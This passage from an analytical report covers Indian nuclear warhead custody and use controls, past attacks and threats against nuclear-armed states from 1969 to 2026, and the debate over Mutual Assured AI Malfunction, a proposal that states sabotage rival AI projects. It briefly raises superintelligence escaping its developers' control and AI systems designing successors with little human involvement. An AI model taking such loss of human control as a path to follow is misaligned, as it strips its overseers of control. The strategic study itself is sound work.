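These reports fit the canister evidence poorly. The former officials were talking particularly about weapons meant for Pakistan, but of the canistered missiles, the Agni-V is meant for China and the Agni-P was not yet in service in January 2026. If part of the force aimed at Pakistan is that ready, the canisters are probably not the reason. India may be keeping complete warheads close to older missiles or aircraft, or the officials may have meant how fast India could fire after it had raised its alert level.

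While India had to bring warheads to its missiles, Pakistani intelligence had some chance of noticing the work. The Federation of American Scientists warns that widely storing missiles in canisters with warheads already attached would remove that warning, and that Pakistan would probably respond by making its own missiles readier to launch. Because Pakistan can't see inside the canisters, it could respond this way even if they contained no warheads.

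### Submarines and SIPRI's twelve warheads

Keeping warheads separate from missiles is much harder on a submarine. India's World, a foreign affairs magazine, points out that a submarine that had to surface during a crisis to assemble its weapons could not guarantee retaliation. The warheads have to be mounted on the missiles in port, as with China's submarines.

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced the first "deterrence patrol" of the submarine INS Arihant in November 2018 but did not say what the submarine had carried. The news site The Wire cited an unnamed former admiral who said that the launch tubes had contained nuclear-tipped missiles.

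SIPRI's 2026 yearbook was the first to count any Indian warheads as deployed. Kristensen and Korda write there that India "may have started occasionally deploying" about 12 of its roughly 190 warheads on one submarine, though with "considerable uncertainty". They base this on India having begun to put missiles in canisters and send submarines on patrol, which suggests that it could be moving towards mating some warheads with missiles in peacetime. For Chinese submarines they also cite private remarks by US officials, but they mention no such source for the Indian one.

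The number 12 seems to come from the submarine's design. Arihant's four launch tubes can hold up to 12 of the small K-15 missiles, and SIPRI assigns one warhead to each. The figure is therefore the most Arihant could carry, and nobody has published a count of what it did carry. SIPRI places all 12 warheads at sea, so it counted no Agni-V as having its warhead fitted in peacetime.

Much of the Indian coverage left out SIPRI's uncertainty. The Wire's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads mounted on missiles during peacetime* omitted it from the headline but italicized SIPRI's words "may now occasionally deploy" in the text. India's World wrote that nobody could verify whether the 2018 patrol was a one-off until the yearbook appeared. But SIPRI based its estimate partly on the patrols themselves, so the estimate can't verify what was on board.

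India's defence ministry has not responded to the estimate, according to a BBC report that India's World cites. The fullest Indian reply is *Understanding SIPRI's Assessment of India's Nuclear Forces* (Parekh, 2026), by a research intern at a New Delhi air-power think tank who does not speak for the government. Parekh does not deny that the submarine carries warheads. He argues that a deterrence patrol requires loaded missile tubes, since an unarmed submarine would deter nobody, and that India's policy has not changed. He writes that most of the warheads remain in central storage, unmated.

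Parekh is right that an armed patrol would be consistent with a promise not to strike first. It would still be a large change in use control, because the crew would have complete weapons on board for the whole patrol. His argument also explains why India would want to arm the boat, but that is weaker than evidence that India has armed it.

Using SIPRI's figures, what the weapons permit compares with the public evidence as follows:

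| Weapons | Warheads assigned | Does the design need a warhead fitted in advance? | Public evidence that India fits them in peacetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and older land missiles | 128 | No | Reported interviews with former officials, mainly about weapons for Pakistan |
| Agni-V | 24 | No, but the canister allows it | General reports of "pre-mating" |
| Agni-P | None yet | No, but the canister allows it | None, as it was not in service in January 2026 |
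| K-15 on Arihant | 12 | Yes, for an armed patrol | An unnamed former admiral, and SIPRI's inference |

SIPRI estimates that the remaining 26 or so warheads are in storage for missiles that are not yet in service. The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal?* (2026) reports the same total from the Federation of American Scientists, but Kristensen leads both estimates, so they are not independent.

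The number at sea may grow. India has launched three more missile submarines and is equipping them for the K-4, a missile with a range of 3,500 km that SIPRI expects in 2027. Together, the three boats have 20 tubes, each holding one missile. Arihant's K-15 can fly only 700 km, so the submarine would have to come fairly close to an enemy's coast to fire it. India will have more reason to keep boats on patrol once they carry the longer-range K-4.

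### Locks, and a submarine out of contact

No published evidence establishes whether Indian warheads have permissive action links (PALs). Pakistani officials claim to have code locks, but India's 2003 statement does not mention them. A lock would have added little while the cores were in a different building from the rest of the warhead, but it becomes important when a complete weapon sits on a missile.

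The evidence for procedures is slightly better. Saran said in 2013 that India applies a two-person rule to "armaments and delivery systems". Officials and officers told Narang, in research published the same year, that "highly centralized procedural control" still existed over the arsenal. The word "procedural" may be significant, since procedures are rules that people can follow without any device to enforce them. Both statements predate the Agni-V's entry into service and Arihant's first announced patrol.

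The submarine is where a lock would be most useful and most awkward. General Krishnaswamy Sundarji, an advocate of Indian nuclear weapons who later led the army, wrote in 1984 that missile submarines posed "serious problems" for command and communications, whereas land missiles were easier to connect reliably. Suppose that Arihant is on patrol with 12 warheads and stops hearing from home. India could have prepared for this in several ways:

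| What the boat carries | If New Delhi has been destroyed | If the radio has merely failed |
|---|---|---|
| Locked weapons and no codes | The crew cannot retaliate | The crew cannot fire by mistake |
| Locked weapons, with codes on board under guard | The crew can retaliate if its orders allow it | Safety depends on the guards and the orders |
| Weapons without locks | The crew can retaliate if its orders allow it | Safety depends on the crew and the orders |

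Parekh's point about empty tubes also applies to the first row. If a submarine needs a code from the capital and the capital is destroyed, the submarine can't retaliate any more than one without warheads could, unless someone in an alternate chain of command survives to send the code. India therefore has a reason to give the crew everything it needs to launch, but its long habit of keeping weapons away from the military is a reason to expect that it won't.

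Under the 2003 statement, a submarine captain has no authority to fire without the Political Council's approval, except perhaps through the unpublished alternate chains of command. Whether he is able to fire without approval is unknown. This problem may arise only some of the time for now, because SIPRI describes the patrols as occasional, and a submarine in port can leave its warheads ashore.

### The move to theatre commands

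India is preparing its largest military reorganisation in decades, but the published plans don't settle how nuclear weapons would be controlled. Business Standard's *Where's the theatre-command plan headed?* (2026) describes a proposal to merge 17 single-service commands into three theatre commands, one facing Pakistan, one facing China and one covering the sea. Each commander would control all the army, navy and air force units assigned to that theatre. The Chief of Defence Staff, India's most senior officer, and a new deputy with authority over operations would be above the theatre commanders.

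The plan for theatre commands is well advanced but not in force. Rediff's *Theatre Commands Plan Gains Momentum* (2026) reported in May that the recommendations had gone to the defence minister. In late October, Rediff reported that they still awaited top-level approval. On 16 November, General N. S. Raja Subramani, the Chief of Defence Staff, told a security summit that the commands were an operational imperative. He expected India to be well on its way to having them before the next summit, according to webindia123's *Theatre Commands are operational imperative, not administrative requirement* (2026).

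The Strategic Forces Command already draws on all three services, so it is not one of the 17 single-service commands. The Week's *Who will control India's nuclear weapons after military theaterisation?* finds no clear decision about its future. India could make it a theatre command, or raise it to the level of a service, as China did with its Rocket Force. The magazine also mentions Pakistan's new strategic commander as a possible model. Any of these could raise the rank of the officer in charge without changing who authorises nuclear use. None of the published descriptions gives a theatre commander that power.

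The difficulty would come from weapons and crews that have both nuclear and conventional roles. SIPRI counts 48 Indian aircraft with nuclear missions that can also drop conventional bombs, and several of India's missile types can carry either kind of warhead. BrahMos, the cruise missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022, is also nuclear-capable, although The Week notes that it is usually seen as conventional. During a war, a theatre commander might be using a squadron for conventional raids when the Strategic Forces Command needed it to collect nuclear bombs. Someone would have to decide which mission came first, and an enemy that noticed the handover could infer that India was preparing nuclear weapons.

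One proposal would create a separate staff to plan nuclear operations, either at the military's joint headquarters or under the national security adviser. The scientists' agencies, the atomic energy department and DRDO, would prefer to put it under the adviser, according to another article in Indian Defence Review, because their representatives would then not serve under military officers.

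## How nuclear-armed states responded to attacks and threats on their own soil

Only a few real cases offer evidence of how a nuclear-armed state would respond to a strike on an AI project. In 1969 the Soviet Union threatened to destroy China's nuclear weapons sites. India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022 and deliberately fired many more in 2025. Since 2024 Ukraine has attacked Russian early-warning radars and bomber bases. None of these led to nuclear use. Outsiders saw very little of what the targeted states' nuclear forces did, because governments hide warhead movements and rarely admit to them later.

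### The Soviet threats against China's nuclear sites

The 1969 Sino-Soviet crisis is the closest case to a strike on a valued programme, although no strike took place. On 2 March Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri river. Moscow responded with counter-attacks, offers to negotiate and hints that it might use nuclear weapons. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010), a study based on memoirs and archives from both countries, finds that Chinese leaders at first dismissed the hints, which came through newspapers and radio broadcasts.

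China's leaders changed their minds in August. On 13 August Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang, where China had important nuclear facilities. Five days later a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official "point blank" what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. On 27 August CIA director Richard Helms told reporters that Moscow had been sounding out foreign governments about such an attack. China began issuing orders for war preparations that day.

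Moscow was probably bluffing. Gerson finds no evidence that it ever seriously contemplated a nuclear strike, and thinks it made the threats to force China to negotiate. But the introduction to the Wilson Center's *New Evidence on Sino-Soviet Rapprochement*, a collection of translated Chinese documents, mentions reports that Soviet leaders considered using nuclear weapons. Both could be true if the defence minister argued for a strike that the rest of the leadership never planned. The CIA thought a conventional air strike on China's nuclear sites was Moscow's most attractive military option, though still risky.

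Chinese leaders had no way to be sure whether the Soviet Union would attack. On 11 September the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport and assured him that Moscow did not want war. Members of China's Politburo later noticed from the minutes that Kosygin had not specifically ruled out a nuclear strike. They also learned that no senior official had met his plane when he got home, and took this to mean that he had not been speaking for his government. Mao Zedong and his defence minister, Lin Biao, concluded that the visit was meant to deceive them. They expected an attack on China's National Day, 1 October. When none came, they decided it would come with the Soviet negotiators' plane, due later that month.

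In mid-October the party told its central leaders to leave Beijing. Mao went to Wuhan and Lin to Suzhou. According to O'Neill's *Nixon intervention saved China from Soviet nuclear attack*, Lin ordered 940,000 soldiers, 4,000 planes and 600 vessels to scatter from their bases. On 18 October Lin issued a directive that his staff rewrote as four orders, known together as the "No. 1 Order". One of them, sent only to the missile force's headquarters, was to make "launching preparations". Gerson writes that this was the only time China had put its nuclear weapons on combat alert.

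Lin insisted that Mao personally approve any launch, and an aide suggested adding "limiting words" to the order because a single shot could start a world war. So Lin raised the missiles' readiness without passing down the authority to fire them. His directive also covered the DF-3, a missile that was not yet operational, which suggests that Lin, the defence minister, did not know exactly what was in the arsenal. The CIA estimated that China had fewer than ten nuclear missiles and a few bombers.

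Historians disagree about whether Mao had approved the alert. Gerson writes that Lin acted without Mao's prior approval, drawing on a memoir by Lin's secretary and on later histories. Lin died in 1971 after an alleged coup attempt, and official Chinese accounts have since described the order as unauthorised, though the party had an obvious motive to say so. Other historians argue that Lin was carrying out Mao's wishes and promptly reported the order to him. Mao had himself suggested the evacuation a few days earlier, so he can hardly have objected to war preparations in general. If Lin did act first, a minister could put the nuclear force on alert without the supreme leader's approval, even though he could not order it to fire.

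China responded mainly by threatening to drag the Soviet Union into an endless ground war, because its leaders doubted that their small nuclear arsenal would deter anyone. Zhou told Kosygin that if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear bases, China "would consider itself at war". In late September China also tested two nuclear devices within a week, though it publicised them much less than earlier tests. It then agreed to talks, which opened on 20 October.

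O'Neill credits President Nixon with preventing the attack by having the Soviet ambassador warned that the United States would retaliate. Gerson traces this story to a 2010 Chinese magazine article and finds that the American archives contradict it.

The Soviet threats got China to negotiate, but they also led to a Chinese alert that Moscow almost certainly neither wanted nor expected. Chinese leaders were reacting to an attack they believed was coming. A government that hears rumours of a plan to destroy its AI projects could also react before anyone has attacked.

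### The missile India fired by mistake

On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed. It carried no warhead, and the crash damaged some property but killed nobody. India said nothing publicly for two days. It then blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable" (DW, *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, 2022).

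Pakistani officers therefore had to judge the missile without an explanation from India. BrahMos flies at nearly three times the speed of sound, so they had only a few minutes, and they could not see whether it carried a warhead. They could see that India had fired one missile, in peacetime, at no apparent target. That made an attack unlikely, much as the small number of missiles on his screen had made Petrov doubt the Soviet alarm of 1983. Pakistan reportedly put some air bases and strike aircraft on alert, but no public account describes it bringing out nuclear warheads. It did not fire back, according to Kimball's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*. It asked for a joint investigation, which India never granted. CISAC, a Stanford University research centre, describes both governments as projecting calm.

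The accident reveals more about India, which fired the missile. In August 2022 an Indian court of inquiry found that three officers had departed from standard procedures, and the air force dismissed them (Kadidal, 2022). The air force gave more detail in a 2024 court filing, which is summarised in *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*, a hostile Pakistani commentary in The Express Tribune. According to that summary, the missile's combat connectors had stayed plugged into a junction box, the convoy commander had not made sure that his crews disconnected them, and the combat team had ignored warnings. Nobody could recall the missile, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* notes that BrahMos seems to have no self-destruct mechanism, whereas India's nuclear-armed missiles do.

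India probably controls its nuclear weapons much more strictly than a conventional missile undergoing maintenance. But the air force that misfired a BrahMos missile into Pakistan in 2022 also flies aircraft with nuclear missions. The checks that failed were procedures, and procedures are the only controls that Indian officials have publicly described for the nuclear arsenal. The government later told a court that the misfire could have led to a "warlike situation", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. If the missile had landed during the fighting of May 2025, Pakistan would have had little reason to think it was an accident.

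### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan that it described as terrorist camps. Pakistan appears to have shot down several Indian aircraft within hours, and the two countries then attacked each other with drones and missiles until a ceasefire on 10 May. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), an early assessment by the political scientist Christopher Clary, warns that both governments made claims they could not support.

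In the early hours of 10 May, India attacked at least eleven military sites. The strike most directly relevant to use control hit Nur Khan air base near Rawalpindi. The base is in the same military cantonment as the Strategic Plans Division, the custodian of Pakistan's warheads, but the Division's offices are more than a kilometre away.

After India hit the Nur Khan airfield, Pakistani leaders did not know whether it would next hit the people who ran the nuclear arsenal. The Week's *Indian strike on Rawalpindi's Nur Khan air base alarmed US* (2025) cites an American official who told The New York Times that Pakistan's deepest fear was the decapitation of its nuclear command, and that it could have taken the strike as a warning. Indian accounts of the strike's intent vary. For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (2026), McClafferty interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former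 officers from the two countries. Former Indian officers told her that the base was not a nuclear target, but one said that its position near a nuclear site was "in a sense a message" that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. McClafferty considers this strike the crisis's most serious risk of inadvertent escalation, meaning escalation by a step that the attacker did not expect the other side to find so threatening.

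Rumours also spread that India had bombed the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha, where Pakistan is thought to store nuclear weapons. The Indian Air Force denied it. Clary found almost nothing to support the story beyond false reports of radiation leaks and videos of unknown origin, at least one of them from a different conflict. India did hit the air base at Sargodha, which made the rumour easier to believe. In a crisis, a false report like this might matter even if the custodians of the warheads knew it was false, because politicians, the public and foreign governments would react to it.

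At about 7.30 that morning Reuters reported, citing Pakistan's military, that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that decides on nuclear use. By 10.30 the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, had told a television channel that the Authority had not met and had no plans to, according to The Express Tribune (2025). He also called nuclear use "a very distant possibility" that people should not even be discussing.

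The announcement was probably a signal, whether or not anyone planned to meet. During the 2019 crisis, the military's spokesman had announced a meeting of the same body and added, "I hope you know what the NCA means". Clary suggests that the 2025 announcement may have prompted US Secretary of State Marco Rubio to make a crucial call to Pakistan's army chief, and that Pakistani leaders then wanted more time to arrange a ceasefire. A meeting is an easy threat to make because it frightens foreign governments without moving any warheads. Asif's denial carries some weight because he was a member of the Authority, but the army ran the nuclear system and the announcement had come from the military.

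It is less clear what the nuclear forces were doing. Arms Control Today's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* relays a New York Times report that top American officials became particularly concerned after the Nur Khan strike. But Clary notes that Vice President J. D. Vance called India's prime minister several hours before the strike, after receiving what CNN's sources described as "alarming intelligence". Nobody has disclosed what it was. Pakistan may have been preparing conventional ballistic missiles, or American intelligence may have noticed a change in Pakistan's nuclear readiness, as it has in earlier crises. McClafferty cites a third explanation from The Wall Street Journal, that American intelligence believed India had launched a BrahMos. Of the three, only a change in nuclear readiness would mean that Pakistan had begun to loosen its controls.

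Pakistan answered the strikes by launching drones and conventional missiles at Indian air bases, but most of these weapons seem to have missed or been shot down. Its officers asked for talks over the military hotline the same morning, and the ceasefire took effect in the afternoon.

McClafferty concludes that India and Pakistan both saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first and believed they could keep the fighting under control. Her interviews are useful evidence of how specialists in the two countries think, but the interviewees spoke after the crisis had ended well, and they were not the people who would have decided whether to use nuclear weapons. Indian analysts concluded that India can strike deep inside Pakistan without risking nuclear war, which Pakistani analysts mostly deny. One interviewee called this disagreement one of the most alarming parts of the crisis because it encourages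 both sides to take more risks next time.

In August 2025 Pakistan announced an Army Rocket Force for conventional missiles. A separate force would make it easier for India to tell whether an incoming missile was conventional or nuclear. General Anil Chauhan, then India's most senior officer and not a neutral judge of Pakistani thinking, told The Week that Pakistan had recognised the danger of using the same missiles for both kinds of mission.

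### Attacks on Russia's radars and bombers

Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but it has attacked parts of Russia's nuclear forces more often than any other country. On 22 May 2024 its drones hit the radar station at Armavir, in southern Russia, which detects ballistic missiles. TWZ's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* described it as apparently the first attack of its kind. Days later, a second raid targeted a radar at Orsk, near the Kazakh border. According to *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024), satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of the two Armavir radars but showed none to the Orsk radar.

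A Ukrainian intelligence source said the stations were monitoring Ukrainian forces. The physicist James Acton calculated that the curve of the earth would hide most drones and aircraft from the Armavir station, though it might detect ballistic missiles fired at Crimea and the surrounding area. He thought it even less plausible that the Orsk station helped Russia in the war. American officials agreed and told Kyiv they were concerned that Russia might think someone was trying to blind it before a nuclear attack.

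Russian doctrine seemed to allow a nuclear response. Overt Defense's *Nuclear Tensions Simmer Following Nuclear Drills & Ukraine Radar Attack* (2024) argued that the raid met one of the published conditions for nuclear use, an attack on sites that the nuclear forces need to retaliate. Russia's defence ministry made no comment at first. On 3 June a deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, threatened an "asymmetrical response" and accused Washington of failing to prevent the attacks. Russian forces were practising with tactical nuclear weapons at the time, but RFE/RL reported that the exercises had begun before the raid, so they cannot have been a response to it.

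The attack therefore at least arguably met one of Russia's written conditions for nuclear use, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons. The damage was limited because the Armavir radar faces south, while American land-based missiles would come over the Arctic, and Russia had other radars and some satellites. Russia would have found it much harder to dismiss a simultaneous attack on several northern radars as part of the war in Ukraine.

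On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian bomber bases, including one in Siberia, with small drones it had smuggled into the country on trucks. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that up to 20 were hit and about half of those destroyed. The bombers had been firing conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, but they also belong to Russia's long-range nuclear force. President Putin told President Trump that he would have to respond, and within days Russia launched a large conventional missile and drone attack on Kyiv and other cities. There is no public evidence that Russia raised the readiness of its nuclear forces.

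Counts of damaged aircraft are unreliable. In January 2026 the same service claimed to have struck at least 15 aircraft on Russian airfields in the previous year (Newdick, 2026, *Ukrainian Drone Strikes On Parked Russian Aircraft Seen In “Greatest Hits” Video*). Either that total leaves out most of the June operation or the first claim was far too high.

The attacks have continued through 2026. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Knocks Out Two of Russia’s Irreplaceable Tu-95 Strategic Bombers* reported in September that Russia had lost two more long-range bombers in six weeks. In October, Ukraine targeted 30 military and defence-industry sites, including airfields and a plant that makes solid rocket fuel, according to the same outlet's *From $100 Million Fighter Jets to Missile Factories*. On 6 December, drones attacked a plant in the Tver region that helps make fuel for the Kh-55 and Kh-101 cruise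 missiles, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Strikes Russian Plant Producing Fuel for Kh-55 and Kh-101 Missiles* (2026). The Kh-55 was designed to carry a nuclear warhead. These reports come from Ukrainian outlets, one of them state-backed, so the number of attacks is better established than the damage.

The factories resemble an AI project more than the radars do, because they make something Russia needs for the future and losing them does not blind or disarm it today. Russia has kept responding with conventional weapons, some of which also serve as nuclear signals. In May 2026 it fired one of its nuclear-capable Oreshnik missiles at Kyiv, which The Week interpreted as intimidation.

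Among these cases, Russia's restraint is the best evidence that leaders are reluctant to use nuclear weapons, because Ukraine could not have retaliated with a nuclear strike of its own. Russian leaders may still have feared what the United States, China or others would do. Russia was also already at war and could respond by firing conventional missiles at Ukraine every night. A government attacked in peacetime would have no ongoing military campaign through which to respond.

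### Why the absence of nuclear use proves so little

In each of these cases, the state had a plausible reason not to use nuclear weapons that was unrelated to locks, codes or custody.

| Case | What outsiders learned of the nuclear forces | Why leaders might not have wanted to use them |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1969 | An alert, revealed later in memoirs | The attack never came |
| Pakistan, March 2022 | No known change | One unarmed missile, and India admitted fault |
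| Russia, May 2024 | An exercise that had already begun | Limited damage to one radar site |
| Pakistan, May 2025 | A meeting announced and denied, and unexplained American intelligence | It could reply with conventional missiles, and Washington offered a way out |
| Russia, June 2025 onwards | No known change | It could reply with conventional missiles |

Use controls can only stop a launch that somebody attempts, and no public record describes anyone attempting one in these crises, with or without authority. If nobody tried to launch, a state with excellent locks would have left the same record as a state with none. The restraint may well have come from fear of retaliation, the lack of any military purpose or moral revulsion. Controls might also have helped in ways outsiders could not see, for instance by giving leaders enough confidence in their forces to wait.

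A larger problem is that every case in the sample ended without nuclear use. Learning what prevents nuclear use would require comparing these crises with similar ones that ended in it, and there are none. The United States made the only nuclear attacks in war, in August 1945, when no other country had the bomb. Including Iran's missile attacks on Israel in 2024 and 2025, or Ukraine's invasion of Russia's Kursk region in 2024, would lengthen the list without adding a different outcome.

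There are also very few cases. Clary counts the May 2025 fighting as only the third case of serious, deadly hostilities between two nuclear states, after those of 1969 and the Kargil war of 1999. Suppose the five cases in the table were independent and each had the same chance of ending in nuclear use. If that chance were 1 per cent, all five would end without nuclear use about 95 per cent of the time, and if it were 10 per cent, they would do so about 59 per cent of the time. The record therefore does little to distinguish a small risk from an alarming one. The cases are in fact neither independent nor alike, since two involve the same Russian president in the same war, and this weakens the evidence further.

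Attackers also avoid targets they think would bring a nuclear response. India sent missiles and drones but kept its army on its own side of the international border. The Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear sites but did not attack them. The known cases are therefore mostly attacks that the attacker expected the victim to tolerate. They show that nuclear-armed states have responded to some conventional strikes on very sensitive places with conventional force. They provide much less guidance about a strike that earlier attackers would have considered too dangerous, such as one meant to cripple a programme that the victim believes it needs to survive.

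## Proposals to attack rival AI projects and the responses expected

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in TIME that countries should agree to halt the most advanced AI development and, to enforce that agreement, "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, made a proposal that could work without a treaty. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper predicted that great powers would sabotage any rival AI project that seemed to threaten their survival, and proposed that governments turn that prospect into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

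Unlike most of the past attacks on nuclear-armed states, MAIM would have governments threaten something the victim may think it cannot afford to lose.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that if only one state had superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities at nearly all mental tasks, it might invent weapons that cancelled out every other state's nuclear deterrent. It might also lose control of the system. Since either outcome would endanger its rivals, they expect a rival to attack the project before it is finished. The attacks could range from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical damage to data centres. If every government expects this, "no power dares attempt an outright grab for strategic monopoly", in a passage Mazarr quotes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

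The clearest trigger they offer is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems design their own successors with almost no human involvement. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to disrupt it.

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but a state practising MAIM strikes first to stop a rival's AI project. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that MAIM doesn't depend on anyone's ability to retaliate, or even on the victim knowing who attacked, because the risk of sabotage can deter a government whoever the saboteur is.

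The scheme works as intended only if a government that loses a training run or a data centre decides that the loss is more bearable than the war it might start by retaliating. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose several ways to make that decision easier. Attackers would start with small, covert sabotage and move up an "escalation ladder" only if the project continued. Governments would discuss in advance which AI projects they could not accept and tie their threats to specific national interests. They would avoid fortifying data centres in ways that looked like a drastic escalation, and would eventually accept inspections.

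Using a ladder of escalation conflicts with attacking anonymously. The attacker is supposed to use each step on the ladder to show the victim how worried it is and what might come next, but an anonymous attack communicates much less. If two rivals each carried out one minor act of sabotage, the victim might mistake the two acts for a single escalating campaign and respond to the wrong country.

### Retaliate, carry on or give way

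The critics mostly doubt that the threat would work, and they expect different things of the government that is attacked.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think a country whose AI project is attacked might retaliate, possibly with nuclear weapons. They list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective, such as an unmistakable red line and a clear view of who has attacked. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. They think the biggest problem is that the victim can deter the sabotage. By their account, for example, the United States declared in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. A Chinese leader might then decide not to attack American data centres, preferring the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

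The example applies less well to other victims. China has publicly promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Russia's published conditions for nuclear use include attacks on sites its nuclear forces need to retaliate, but an ordinary data centre is not obviously such a site.

David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), expects the victim of an attack to repair the damage and continue. Developers watch a training run closely and can go back to a saved copy if something spoils it. Malware that destroys hardware would have to work on many kinds of machine run by different organisations, and switching off the power could stop it. He notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably hit only about 11 per cent of those it could have affected. In the tabletop exercises he draws on, players acting as the American and Chinese governments often sabotaged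 each other's projects covertly, and both sides continued, but more slowly. Neither cyberattacks nor missile strikes had halted AI development in the games he had seen, though he warns that the sample is small.

This would be a fairly mild response, but Abecassis doesn't find it reassuring. If sabotage only delays a project, it will hardly deter a government that believes it is competing for world domination. The attacker would have to threaten something worse, such as strikes on targets unrelated to AI. That changes the threat from denial (making the project fail) to punishment (making the victim suffer), and he thinks punishment is much more likely to get out of control.

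Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy institute, had raised similar doubts in 2025. They argued that stopping development under threat would harm a government about as much as being attacked, so it might as well continue. Their other objections, which Mazarr restates in his later essay, were that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to attack, because progress comes in small steps that spies can't measure reliably. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watched the other with near-paranoia.

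Whether an attack would take "hundreds" of strikes depends on the attacker's goal. Destroying a country's whole AI industry might take that many. Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind the few enormous sites that train the most advanced models, which are hard to hide or bury because they give off so much heat. Hitting those would take far fewer weapons and might gain the attacker only some months.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis republished by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is the only one of these critics to put numbers on the victim's response. He assumes that the United States leads and China attacks, and gives these estimates, each assuming that the earlier ones hold:

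| Claim | Delaney's estimate | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| China expects superintelligence in American hands alone to leave it almost powerless | about 70% | 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% | 42% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% | about 25% |

Delaney presents the 25 per cent as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. By his own definition, the second row already includes that delay, so his figures imply a 42 per cent chance of it. The 25 per cent in the last row also requires the United States to back down. His figures leave about a 17 per cent chance (0.42 × 0.4) that China's attacks do serious damage and the United States does not back down. That could mean anything from rebuilding underground to a nuclear exchange, and he doesn't estimate how likely each outcome is.

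One analyst, who has no data to support his judgements, thinks American leaders would want to avoid a major war and could accept a future shared with China, though hawks might treat negotiation as surrender. He also expects China to start with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before anything worse.

### The reply from Hendrycks and Khoja

Hendrycks and Khoja, a researcher at the same centre, answered most of these objections in September 2025. They argue that the critics mainly describe the dangers of a race to superintelligence and blame them on MAIM. Even without MAIM, poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack, and a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models. In their view, an agreed escalation ladder would at least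 give frightened governments other steps to take first.

They also deny that a useful threat needs a precise red line. They cite American generals, who have indicated that sufficiently destructive cyberattacks on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly where that line is, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Wildeford and Delaney use almost the same fact to argue the opposite. The example does suggest that a vague threat can deter, but this threat protects the victim of a cyberattack. If it works for the power grid, a government could extend it to data centres, which would make MAIM harder to carry out.

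Their comparison of MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force has a similar weakness. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the case is weak evidence of how Russia or China would respond to an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a government that expected increasingly harsh sabotage would pursue superintelligence no matter what. Even if one did, they argue, sabotage would still be worthwhile because it would slow the project, steer it away from the riskiest methods and force the government to spend money on protection. If the government fortified its project and refused to negotiate even after several rounds of sabotage, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions and could consider "sober next steps".

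A government that had just lost part of a data centre would have an ordinary reason to fortify the rest, whatever it intended to do with the AI. The attacks would therefore tend to produce the behaviour that justifies harsher attacks. This seems to be the weakest point in the reply, because the ladder is supposed to limit escalation.

Mazarr recommends nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would hide, disperse and defend its own so that nobody could expect a first strike to succeed. He compares this to the Cold War, when he thinks peace rested on each side's certainty that the other could retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes that the United States build an AI industry that can survive attacks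 and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whoever wins the race.

If China moved its largest data centres into mountains, this would be stabilising by Mazarr's reasoning, at least if China also kept its promise not to attack, but under MAIM it could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. An American government that had not decided which view it held could easily misjudge the move.

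### RAND's studies of preventive attack

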